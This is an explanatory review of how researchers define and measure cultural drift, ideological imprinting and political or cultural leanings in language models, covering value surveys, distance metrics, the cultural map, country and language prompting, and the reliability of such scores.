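# Cultural drift and ideological imprinting in language models: what the terms mean and how they have been measured

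## What cultural drift and ideological imprinting mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lean in different directions on moral and political questions, depending on the company that built the model, the language of the question and the text used in training. "Cultural drift" and "ideological imprinting" describe how such leanings change and where they come from, but neither term has an agreed definition. Both had established uses in other fields before researchers applied them to language models, and those researchers have used them, along with several near-synonyms, for quite different measurements.

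*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, in response to bland prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." One comparison was between US companies' models prompted in English and Chinese companies' models prompted in Chinese. The people whom the American models described more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. So someone who asks about a Hong Kong politician may get a more favourable description from one model than from another, even without asking for an opinion.

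That gap shows how two groups of models differed at one time, but not whether either group had changed or what in their training led to their positions.

### Training and measurement

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and often does not behave like an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on example prompts and answers to make similar answers more likely. In *preference optimisation*, they use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Some methods first train a separate model to predict which answers people like, then reward the language model for answers with high predicted scores. Others, such as direct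 preference optimisation, use the pairs without a separate model. Researchers often call everything after pretraining "post-training".

Any of these stages could introduce a leaning. The corpus may contain more of one country's newspapers than another's. The example answers may favor one side on immigration, or the people who compared answers may have preferred one side. To find out which stage introduced the leaning, researchers need *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in its training. For instance, in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 training steps, depending on the dataset, and asked each one the same questions. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model because companies release finished versions and keep the intermediate copies private.

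A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The next layer computes a new list from this one, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next word. An *internal measure* uses hidden states or gradients, which measure how much the output probabilities would change if those numbers changed slightly. Most studies of values in language models score only the text the model produces.

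Scoring text by hand is slow, and 19 models describing 3,991 people can produce more than 75,000 descriptions in a single language. Researchers therefore usually use a *model judge*, a language model that scores the answers. Bhatia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort answers by *stance*, meaning whether an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on an issue. Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Buyl and colleagues instead gave each description back to the model that had written it, in a fresh conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Asking separately kept any hint of an opinion test out of the first prompt. But because each model graded its own work, part of a gap between two models could come from how they grade rather than what they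 wrote.

Buyl and colleagues tagged their political figures with 61 labels, such as a positive or a negative attitude to the European Union. For every combination of model and language, they averaged the scores of all the people under each label, which gave 61 numbers per combination. They charted the results with *principal component analysis*, a method that is often used in this research. It finds the direction along which the combinations differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and uses the two as the axes of a chart. Here the first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation and the second for 11.3%, so the chart leaves out about a third of it.

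The calculation does not name the axes. Buyl and colleagues interpret the first as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, but another reader might label it differently. The axes also depend on which models are in the sample, and adding a few unusual models can rotate them. Two charts from different years therefore cannot show that a model moved unless both sets of points are on the same axes.

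### Drift in the study of cultural evolution

Archaeologists and anthropologists took the term "drift" from genetics, where it means that a gene variant becomes more or less common through luck in reproduction, not because of any advantage it gives. Shennan (2008) describes a cultural counterpart, in which a practice can become more or less common without anybody preferring it, because whom people copy may depend simply on whom they meet.

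In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) turned this into a model with testable predictions. A population has N individuals, each carrying one variant, such as a first name or a pottery motif. At every time step, N new individuals replace the old ones. Each newcomer copies the variant of a randomly chosen predecessor with probability 1 − μ, and introduces a variant that nobody had before with probability μ. A variant's chance of being copied depends only on how many people already have it. In the long run, the chance that two randomly chosen individuals carry the same variant is 1/(1 + 2Nμ). With 250 individuals and an innovation rate of 0.008, this chance is one in five.

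Bentley and colleagues simulated the model on a computer, counted variants over many steps, and got close to a power law, P(v) = C/v^α, where P(v) is the proportion of variants that occur with frequency v, and C and α are constants. In such a distribution, many variants are rare and a few are very popular. They found the same shape in American first names, in citations between patents and in the decoration of pottery from Neolithic settlements near Bonn. They also tested a prediction about first names. The 1990 US census sample contains 4,275 female first names and 1,219 male ones. If names spread by random copying, α should be about 0.13 higher for girls than for boys given that ratio, and the difference in twentieth-century baby-name records is 0.14.

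Drift in this sense has no direction. Some new names will become popular, but nobody can predict which ones. Drift is also a property of a population, not of a single person. Bentley and colleagues value the model mainly as a null hypothesis. It gives the pattern that chance alone would produce, and a researcher who thinks people prefer some variant has to show that the data depart from that pattern.

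### Imprinting in the study of organisations

The idea of ideological imprinting goes back to 1965, when the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that the resources available when a firm is founded shape the firm, and that its early structures outlast those conditions because tradition, vested interests and ideology make change difficult. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik later gave imprinting a general definition, which *Defending Mao's Dream* (Wang, Du and Marquis, 2019) adopts. Under this definition, a person or organisation takes on features of its surroundings during "a brief period of susceptibility", and those features last even though the surroundings change considerably.

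Wang and colleagues use "ideological imprinting" to describe what happened to Chinese politicians who joined the Communist Party under Mao, when new members intensively studied a doctrine that treated private business owners as class enemies. The researchers studied 760 mayors in 242 cities between 2001 and 2013 and measured how many private firms won seats on political councils, which mayors had a large say in awarding. Cities whose mayors had joined the party before the economic reforms of 1978 gave fewer seats to private firms. The effect was stronger where the mayor had been young during the Cultural Revolution.

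The joining date is a proxy for belief here, so the causal claim is an inference. To check it, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each city's party secretary, who has less responsibility for business, and found no effect. This result is expected if the mayor's own outlook mattered, and hard to explain if some cities were just more hostile to private firms whoever ran them.

Later surroundings also changed the strength of the imprint, which grew in provinces with a strong communist legacy and faded in cities with more economic development. *Waking from Mao's Dream* (Marquis and Qiao, 2018) found a similar pattern among private entrepreneurs between 1993 and 2012. Founders with a communist imprint were slower to seek foreign capital and to expand abroad, and the effect weakened when the government supplied credible information that contradicted the old doctrine. Marquis and Qiao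 call the body that leaves the mark the "imprinter", and they partly study how an imprinter can undo its own work. In a plain-language summary for LSE Business Review, they call the influence "enduring but changeable". In this literature, an influence can therefore fade under pressure and still count as an imprint.

### The same words applied to language models

Das (2025) uses both terms together but defines neither. He proposes "Neural DNA", a set of quantities computed from a network's internals. One of them, the belief vector, measures how the probability of the model's output would respond to small changes in the hidden state, averaged over texts from a given culture. Das calls it a "critical diagnostic" for cultural drift and ideological imprinting, and treats its length as a measure of how intense the drift is. But the calculation uses one model and one set of texts, with no earlier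 state to compare against. Elsewhere in the same work, he suggests comparing a parent model with its fine-tuned descendants, which would provide that earlier state.

In *CulSTAR*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) explicitly define "cultural drift" as a model weakening, replacing or contradicting a cultural constraint from earlier in a conversation while the constraint still applies. For example, a user mentions that the dinner guests keep halal, and ten turns later the model proposes a pork dish. Zheng and colleagues separate this from forgetting, since a model may still be able to state that the guests keep halal and yet write a menu that ignores it. The constraint comes from the culture of the user or the scenario, so a model could drift in this sense without changing its own answers to questions about religion or family.

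*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) uses "cultural value drift" in another sense, to describe changes in values between a text and a model's summary of it. For example, a 2021 version of GPT-3 recast a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as an argument for controlling immigration. Because the comparison starts from a human-written document, it measures how the model alters the values expressed in other people's writing.

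Bhatia and colleagues use the term "value drifts", without the word "cultural", for shifts in a model's expressed values over the course of training. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They measure the drift for each stance by subtracting the earlier checkpoint's probability from the later one's.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) uses "ideological generalisation" as its main term, rather than "drift" or "imprinting". The term means that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject, such as economics, shifts its answers on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice. The paper also compares the fine-tuned model with the original model given a few of the training examples in its prompt, to separate the effect of training from the effect of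 seeing the examples.

| Term | Source | First point of comparison | Second point of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural drift and ideological imprinting | Das | One model's internals on texts from one culture | None |
| Cultural drift | Zheng and colleagues | Cultural constraints from earlier in a conversation | The model's later turns |
| Cultural value drift | *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* | A source text | The model's summary of it |
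| Value drift | Bhatia and colleagues | Stances at one checkpoint | Stances at a later checkpoint |
| Ideological generalisation | Graham and colleagues | The model before narrow fine-tuning | The same model afterwards, on subjects outside the training data |

A result on one row is very weak evidence about the others. For example, two checkpoints with identical stances on immigration might both distort a speech about it, and a model that changed a lot in training might still follow a user's dietary rules for twenty turns.

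### Working definitions

The definitions that follow are working definitions. Authors differ, and someone who follows Zheng and colleagues' usage is not making a mistake.

- A **position** is where a model's answers place it on some scale of values at one moment.
- **Cultural drift** is a change in the cultural values a model expresses, between two stated points of comparison.
- **Ideological imprinting** is a lasting political leaning in a model that researchers can trace to a particular training source or choice.

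Identifying a model's political position takes one measurement and doesn't require a neutral zero point, which nobody agrees on anyway. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that political scientists define ideology by the pattern of positions someone expresses, not by distance from a neutral baseline. Buyl and colleagues likewise decline to say which of their models are neutral and which are biased. Their findings are a large, carefully collected set of positions. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, went further and reported the study as suggesting that models tend to "adopt" the perspectives of the companies and countries behind them. Adopting is a process, and the study measured only where the models ended up. Buyl and colleagues themselves write that a model's stance "appears to reflect" its creators' worldview.

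Measuring drift requires two measurements made with the same questions in the same wording and language, the same settings for generating answers, and the same judge. If a researcher scores last year's model with one judge and this year's with another, the difference between the scores mixes any change in the model with the change in judge. The two measurements also need an order, such as an earlier and a later version, or an input and an output. A single version of a model that answers differently in Chinese and in English has two positions, but the difference between them is not drift, however large, because the model has not changed.

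To establish imprinting, a researcher also has to show that a particular source or choice produced the leaning. The cleanest way is to train copies of one model on data that differ only in the suspected ingredient. Graham and colleagues come close to this by giving the same 200 economics questions right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers and fine-tuning a separate copy on each set. The leaning must then be shown to persist. A saved model does not change on its own, so the useful test is whether the leaning survives something that might have removed it, above all further training on other material. Researchers have not agreed on how much further training a leaning should survive to count as imprinting.

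### Where the older meanings break down

Random copying is a poor description of how a model acquires its values. Pretraining does copy, in a sense, but developers choose and filter the corpus, and training pushes the model towards the text in it. Preference optimisation is even less random, since its purpose is to make some answers more likely than others. In cultural evolution, most of this would count as selection. Drift in a language model is also of interest because of its direction, towards one country's outlook or away from another's, whereas random copying has no preferred direction.

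A model's answers vary from one run to the next even when the model has not changed, and also with small differences in a question's wording. Researchers need to know how large a difference chance would produce before they call a difference drift. Bhatia and colleagues therefore drew five answers to every question at every checkpoint, and Graham and colleagues average over repeated answers for the same reason.

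The older idea of imprinting carries over better, but it depends on a sensitive period, a time when the person or firm is unusually open to influence and after which the same influence would have much less effect. None of the work on language models described above assumes or demonstrates such a period. The nearest candidate is a result from Bhatia and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning mostly set their models' values and that preference optimisation afterwards rarely changed them. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values and so give the model little to learn from. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed, preference optimisation did change the models' values. A proper test for a sensitive period would give the same material to copies of one model at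 different stages of training and check whether it changes the model's values early in training but not late.

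## Giving models value surveys and comparing them with people

The most direct way to find a model's position is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, have already written questions and collected answers from many thousands of people. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so researchers don't have to interpret free text, and they can compare the model's answers with people's.

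A population's answer to a question is a distribution, such as 60% agreeing and 40% disagreeing, so researchers want a distribution from the model too. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask once and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as its next word. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the second method, ignoring all other possible next words and rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every company gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead had each model write out the percentages.

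### Similarity of answer distributions

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compare the model's distribution P with a country's distribution Q, and then average the result over all the questions:

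similarity = 1 − √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) )

Here M is the average of P and Q. D(P‖M) is the sum, over the options, of P(i) × log(P(i)/M(i)), which is zero when P and M are identical and grows as they become more different. The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Durmus and colleagues use the distance, and *CultureBank* (2024), which follows their evaluation, writes out the square root.

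Suppose a model gives 80% to "agree" and 20% to "disagree", while country A splits 60/40 and country B splits 30/70. For country A, M is 70/30. With logarithms in base 2, the two D terms are 0.037 and 0.033, and their average is 0.035. The distance is the square root of that average, 0.19, so the similarity is 0.81. For country B, M is 55/45, the distance is 0.44 and the similarity is 0.56. Without the square root, the similarities would be 0.97 and 0.81, so a score of 0.81 could belong to either country, depending on the formula.

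The score also depends on how certain the model is. A model that always answers "agree" shares the majority view of country A, but its similarity to A is only 0.51, lower than the 80/20 model's similarity to country B, where most people disagree with it. In practice, models trained on human feedback often put nearly all their probability on one option. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

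Many survey options have an order, which the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Yet both models have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of zero. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from one. The "fair amount" model then scores 0.67 and the "not at all" model scores 0.

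The OpinionQA dataset has 1,498 questions from Pew polls of Americans and is used to compare models with 60 groups within the US population. It was first used to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which are now of historical interest. On most topics, these models were about as far from the general public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's davinci, a base model, was almost equally close to liberals (0.774, where higher means closer) and to the very conservative (0.772). The later text-davinci-003, tuned on human feedback, was further from both groups (0.721 and 0.661), especially the very conservative. Part of that drop probably comes from the model's near-certain answers. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans shares.

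Durmus and colleagues found that the answers of one model from the AI company Anthropic most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Liu and colleagues used 144 World Values Survey questions and the Wasserstein score, and found much the same with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek-R1's answers were closer to those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) than to those of people in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to those of people in China.

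A country can also get a high score because its answers are close to the global average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed all countries as close to the middle of nearly every scale, so India looked like the best-represented country only because it is near that average. Liu and colleagues checked for this effect by computing how close the average human distribution is to each country's. DeepSeek-R1 had a high raw score for Chile but was less similar to it than the average human distribution was. The model was about as close to the United States as that average was.

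### Placement on the cultural map

The other common method plots each country as a point on a chart. The horizontal axis of the Inglehart-Welzel *cultural map* runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation and quality of life). The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones. Tao, Viberg and colleagues rebuilt the map and placed five OpenAI models on it in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and later extended the study to models from 2024.

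They started from 393,536 individual responses in the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The map uses ten questions. They cover:

- happiness, trust in other people and national pride
- respect for authority and the importance of God
- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable
- signing petitions
- which aims the country should put first, such as keeping order or protecting free speech
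- which qualities children should learn at home

Tao and colleagues standardised the answers and applied principal component analysis, then rotated the two axes so that each question bears mainly on one of them. They rescaled each person's two scores, PC1 and PC2, with fixed constants:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's point is the average of its respondents' scores. The two axes account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents.

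The researchers placed each model by running its answers through the same calculation, using the means, weights and constants from the human data. Adding another model therefore cannot rotate the axes. It could in the chart by Buyl and colleagues, because those axes were calculated from the models' own scores. Some survey questions, such as those about national pride and signing petitions, do not apply to a language model. Tao and colleagues handled this by telling the model that it was "an average human being", in ten slightly different wordings, and averaging the results. Liu and colleagues instead dropped questions that depend on personal experience.

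The models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024, were all on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models varied more on the vertical axis, without a trend over time.

More recent surveys have mostly found the same result on the horizontal axis. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, and all those they could place were again in the self-expressive half. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a different survey, in which people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus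 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the scenarios with no society named, and then to estimate the average rating in each society. For three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. When the same ratings were compared with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

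Some researchers instead use the scales of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which score a population on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each score is a weighted sum of differences between average answers. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the questionnaire 50 times to each of eight models and added up each model's distances from six countries across all six dimensions. Five models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both DeepSeek models, were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, which hardly fits a simple account of Western bias. The study compared only six countries, though, so a model's answers may still differ considerably from those of its closest country.

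Studies disagree about whether Chinese models are an exception. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using a moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable. They measured cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of high and low ratings and can run from −1 to 1. On the World Values Survey questions, the models were 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) instead scored models on Hofstede's dimensions through their reactions to debate statements, and found that two Chinese models prompted in Chinese closely reflected Chinese values in aggregate.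 Haslett and colleagues tested many more models and compared them directly with individual respondents, so their result deserves more weight for survey questions. It may not carry over to other material, since Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between Chinese and American models in how they describe political figures.

### Telling the model which country to speak for

If a model's default answers favour some countries, an obvious remedy is to name the country in the prompt. Tao and colleagues told each model that it was an average human being "born in" and "living in" a given country, and measured how far its answers were from that country's real position.

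| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that came closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average gap by about a third. The gap for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the gap for Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and those for Switzerland and Luxembourg also grew much larger. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to these three countries, and naming the country moved its answers further away. Similarly, when Luther and Brown asked eight models for French answers, all eight gave answers closer to the United States than to France.

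Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also move its answers in the right direction but too far. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", an answer chosen by about 31% of Russians. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model's explanation cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. Durmus and colleagues read this as a possible stereotype, perhaps because its training data included little text about what Russians actually think.

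The wording of the request also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 12 countries besides the United States. They compared a prompt in the local language that named no country with three that did, also in that language: "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to people's real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English with no country named. A negative number means the answers moved further from the real ones.

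| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, but GPT-5.4's forecasts closed only about a fifth of its initial average gap of 0.343. No prompt could have closed the gap entirely, because each response was a single option. For example, if a country splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, the best single answer is still off by 0.4.

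The gains were largest on questions about religion and much smaller on questions about trust in institutions and about democracy. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains, while Britain, Canada and the United States had much smaller ones. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions. Eriksson and colleagues found similarly uneven results for everyday norms. The models could partly tell which societies are stricter about kissing and flirting, but could hardly tell which are stricter about talking or reading a newspaper. Over all 150 scenarios, the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the real ones.

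This seems to conflict with the exaggerated Russian answer, but both results could have the same cause. People write a lot about national differences in religion and sexual morality, and much less about whether it is acceptable to read a newspaper at a party. A model trained on that writing could exaggerate the differences it covers and miss the rest. Eriksson and colleagues suggest the first half of this explanation for their own results, though their data cannot distinguish missing knowledge from prompts that failed to elicit it.

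### Asking in another language

Another possible remedy is to ask the question in the country's language. When Durmus and colleagues tried this with Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues, however, tested eight languages and ten countries, with and without other ways of steering the model, and found that matching the language brought the answers closer to the country's in over 82% of 240 cases.

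The two studies set different standards. Durmus and colleagues asked whether, say, Russia became the country most similar to the model, while Liu and colleagues asked only whether the similarity increased. DeepSeek-R1's similarity to China rose from 0.817 in English to 0.850 in Chinese, which meets Liu and colleagues' standard but is still well below the model's 0.897 with the United States in English. The studies also used different models and ways of obtaining distributions, so the older result may partly reflect an older model.

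Other work on recent models finds small or mixed effects. The language-only column in the table above is negative for three of the four models. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, matching the language to the participants' nationality raised similarity on the World Values Survey by about 0.04, and giving the model a matching nationality raised it by about the same amount. The two increases combined would not close a gap of 0.30.

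Language is a poor guide to a country, since many countries share a language. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire in the survey of everyday norms, but respondents in the two countries answered differently. None of the four models tested by Eriksson and colleagues reproduced that difference in English or in Arabic, even when the prompt named the country.

### What a distance leaves open

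All these scores measure how far a model's answers are from a population's, so they show the model's position rather than its drift. Repeating the same survey on successive versions can show drift. Tao and colleagues did this with five models, although they could test GPT-3 with only one of their ten wordings.

Measuring a distance also doesn't identify its cause. Tao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the tilt towards self-expression: the English prompts, the mix of text in the training data, and the values of the American developers. All three would put the models in roughly the same place on the map. Haslett and colleagues add that Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models, which would pass on American leanings without anyone deciding to. They call their explanations speculative because the companies keep their training data secret.

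It is hard to tell from a model's survey answers what caused its views, as studies of human feedback show. Santurkar and colleagues found that the Americans whom models tuned on human feedback matched best were more liberal, educated and wealthy than those whom base models matched best. The ranking of groups changed, but this did not mean a closer match with liberals, since the tuned model text-davinci-003 was further from them than the base model davinci was. The models in such a comparison can also differ in ways other than this training. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of human feedback training directly and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. The two results are compatible, because a model's best match could shift from one group of Americans to another while the United States remained its closest country.

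### Whether a national average can stand for a culture

Both methods treat a country as a unit, even though people within a country disagree. The map loses more of this disagreement than GlobalOpinionQA does. If half a country thinks abortion is never justifiable and the other half thinks it always is, GlobalOpinionQA keeps the split, while the map places the country in the middle, a position nobody holds. GlobalOpinionQA takes each question separately, though, so it does not show whether the people who oppose abortion are also the ones who distrust the government.

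A group's average answers can poorly represent the answers of its individual members. Haslett and colleagues found that, on their moral questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging hides "significant variability in opinions within a country" but defend it as a simplification needed for any comparison. Users of the map have a stronger defense, which is that national averages differ in stable and meaningful ways. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar dimensions at different times and in independent studies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.83 to 0.90 between self-expression values and indices of democracy, and quotes Inglehart's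 remark that the dimension is "difficult to avoid finding" in any broad range of societies. Some evidence also supports grouping people by country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that country explained more of the variation in people's judgments of social situations than age or gender did, although people agreed least about situations set in their own country.

These replies justify using averages to compare countries, but not treating the average as a typical citizen's view. Telling a model to answer as "an average human being" from Jordan encourages readers to make that mistake. The replies also concern human answers. Tao and colleagues note that people's survey answers correlate with their behavior, and warn against assuming the same of a language model.

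Averages also hide disagreement among Americans. A model's answers can be closer to the American average than to any other country's and still be far from those of many Americans. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, the questions that most separated the models from Chinese respondents included ones about homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment, on which Americans are divided. None of the models tested with OpinionQA, which splits Americans into groups, represented people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well.

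## How far survey scores can be trusted

A model's distance from a country, or its position on the cultural map, describes the model only if its answers stay much the same when researchers ask the same questions in a different way. If small changes in presentation change the answers a lot, a gap between two models may only reflect how the researchers asked.

### Three assumptions behind a score

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identify three assumptions common in survey studies and test them on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Stability* means that a model's answers stay much the same when a question's presentation changes but its meaning does not. *Extrapolability* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a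 chosen culture.

One study tested the stability of survey answers by changing only the format of 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

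In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote job application cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers then varied the number of points on the rating scale, the role given to the model, whether it compared two letters or rated each alone, and whether it had to give reasons. Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three dimensions. Some of these changes could justify a different rating, since a career coach and a job applicant might reasonably judge a letter differently. Reversing a list of options is better evidence that scores are unreliable, because the order gives no reason to answer differently.

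To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, regrouped them using fewer dimensions, and measured how well the groupings matched. The match was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, where 1 means identical groupings. Some of that rise is automatic, because five dimensions share most of their data with all six. Real national scores behaved in much the same way. Whether the answers come from people or from a model, a country's individualism score does little to predict its other scores, so the result is a reason for caution about Hofstede's dimensions as much as about language models.

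To test steerability, they asked each model to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and people's was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. Using software to optimise the prompt on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, real answers from another country would usually have been a better guide than the model's. Part of the gap probably arises because a model's single answer can be at the end of a scale, where national averages rarely are. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country brought GPT-4o closer to most countries. The two results are compatible because a model can move closer and still be far away.

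Khan and colleagues showed that leaving out a neutral option can make a survey's results misleading. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of countries from a set of 11, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

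A researcher would report a national bias using only the first scale, but perfect impartiality using only the second. The second result undermines the claim that the forced choices reveal a deeply held ranking of nationalities. It does not prove that GPT-4o has no leaning, because training may have taught it to answer such questions neutrally.

### Noise compared with the differences between models

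Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the problem. They rebuilt the cultural map from 88 countries and gave its ten questions to twelve models, using 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one used phrases such as "We'd love to hear", and the combative one asked for a direct, decisive answer. They also asked each question ten times in one fixed wording with different random seeds, which control the chance element in a model's answers. For each model and question, they calculated:

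noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of the model's answers across the seeds and across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers to the question. When the ratio is above 1, asking the question once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

GPT-4o's answers about which aims a country should put first had a standard deviation of 0.42 across seeds and 1.14 across prompts, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.67. The ratio of noise to the spread between models is therefore (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3. Adding the two deviations is a cautious choice. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.21 and a ratio of 1.8.

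The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which it could be calculated, and exceeded 2 for 14. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on only two. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. For scale, Finland and Jordan are about four units apart on Tao and colleagues' version of the map.

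The lean towards self-expression persisted in all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, but the models' horizontal positions in the neutral tone ranged from 0.88 to 6.05. The evidence supports a shared lean, but not the claim that a particular model is closest to, say, Finland.
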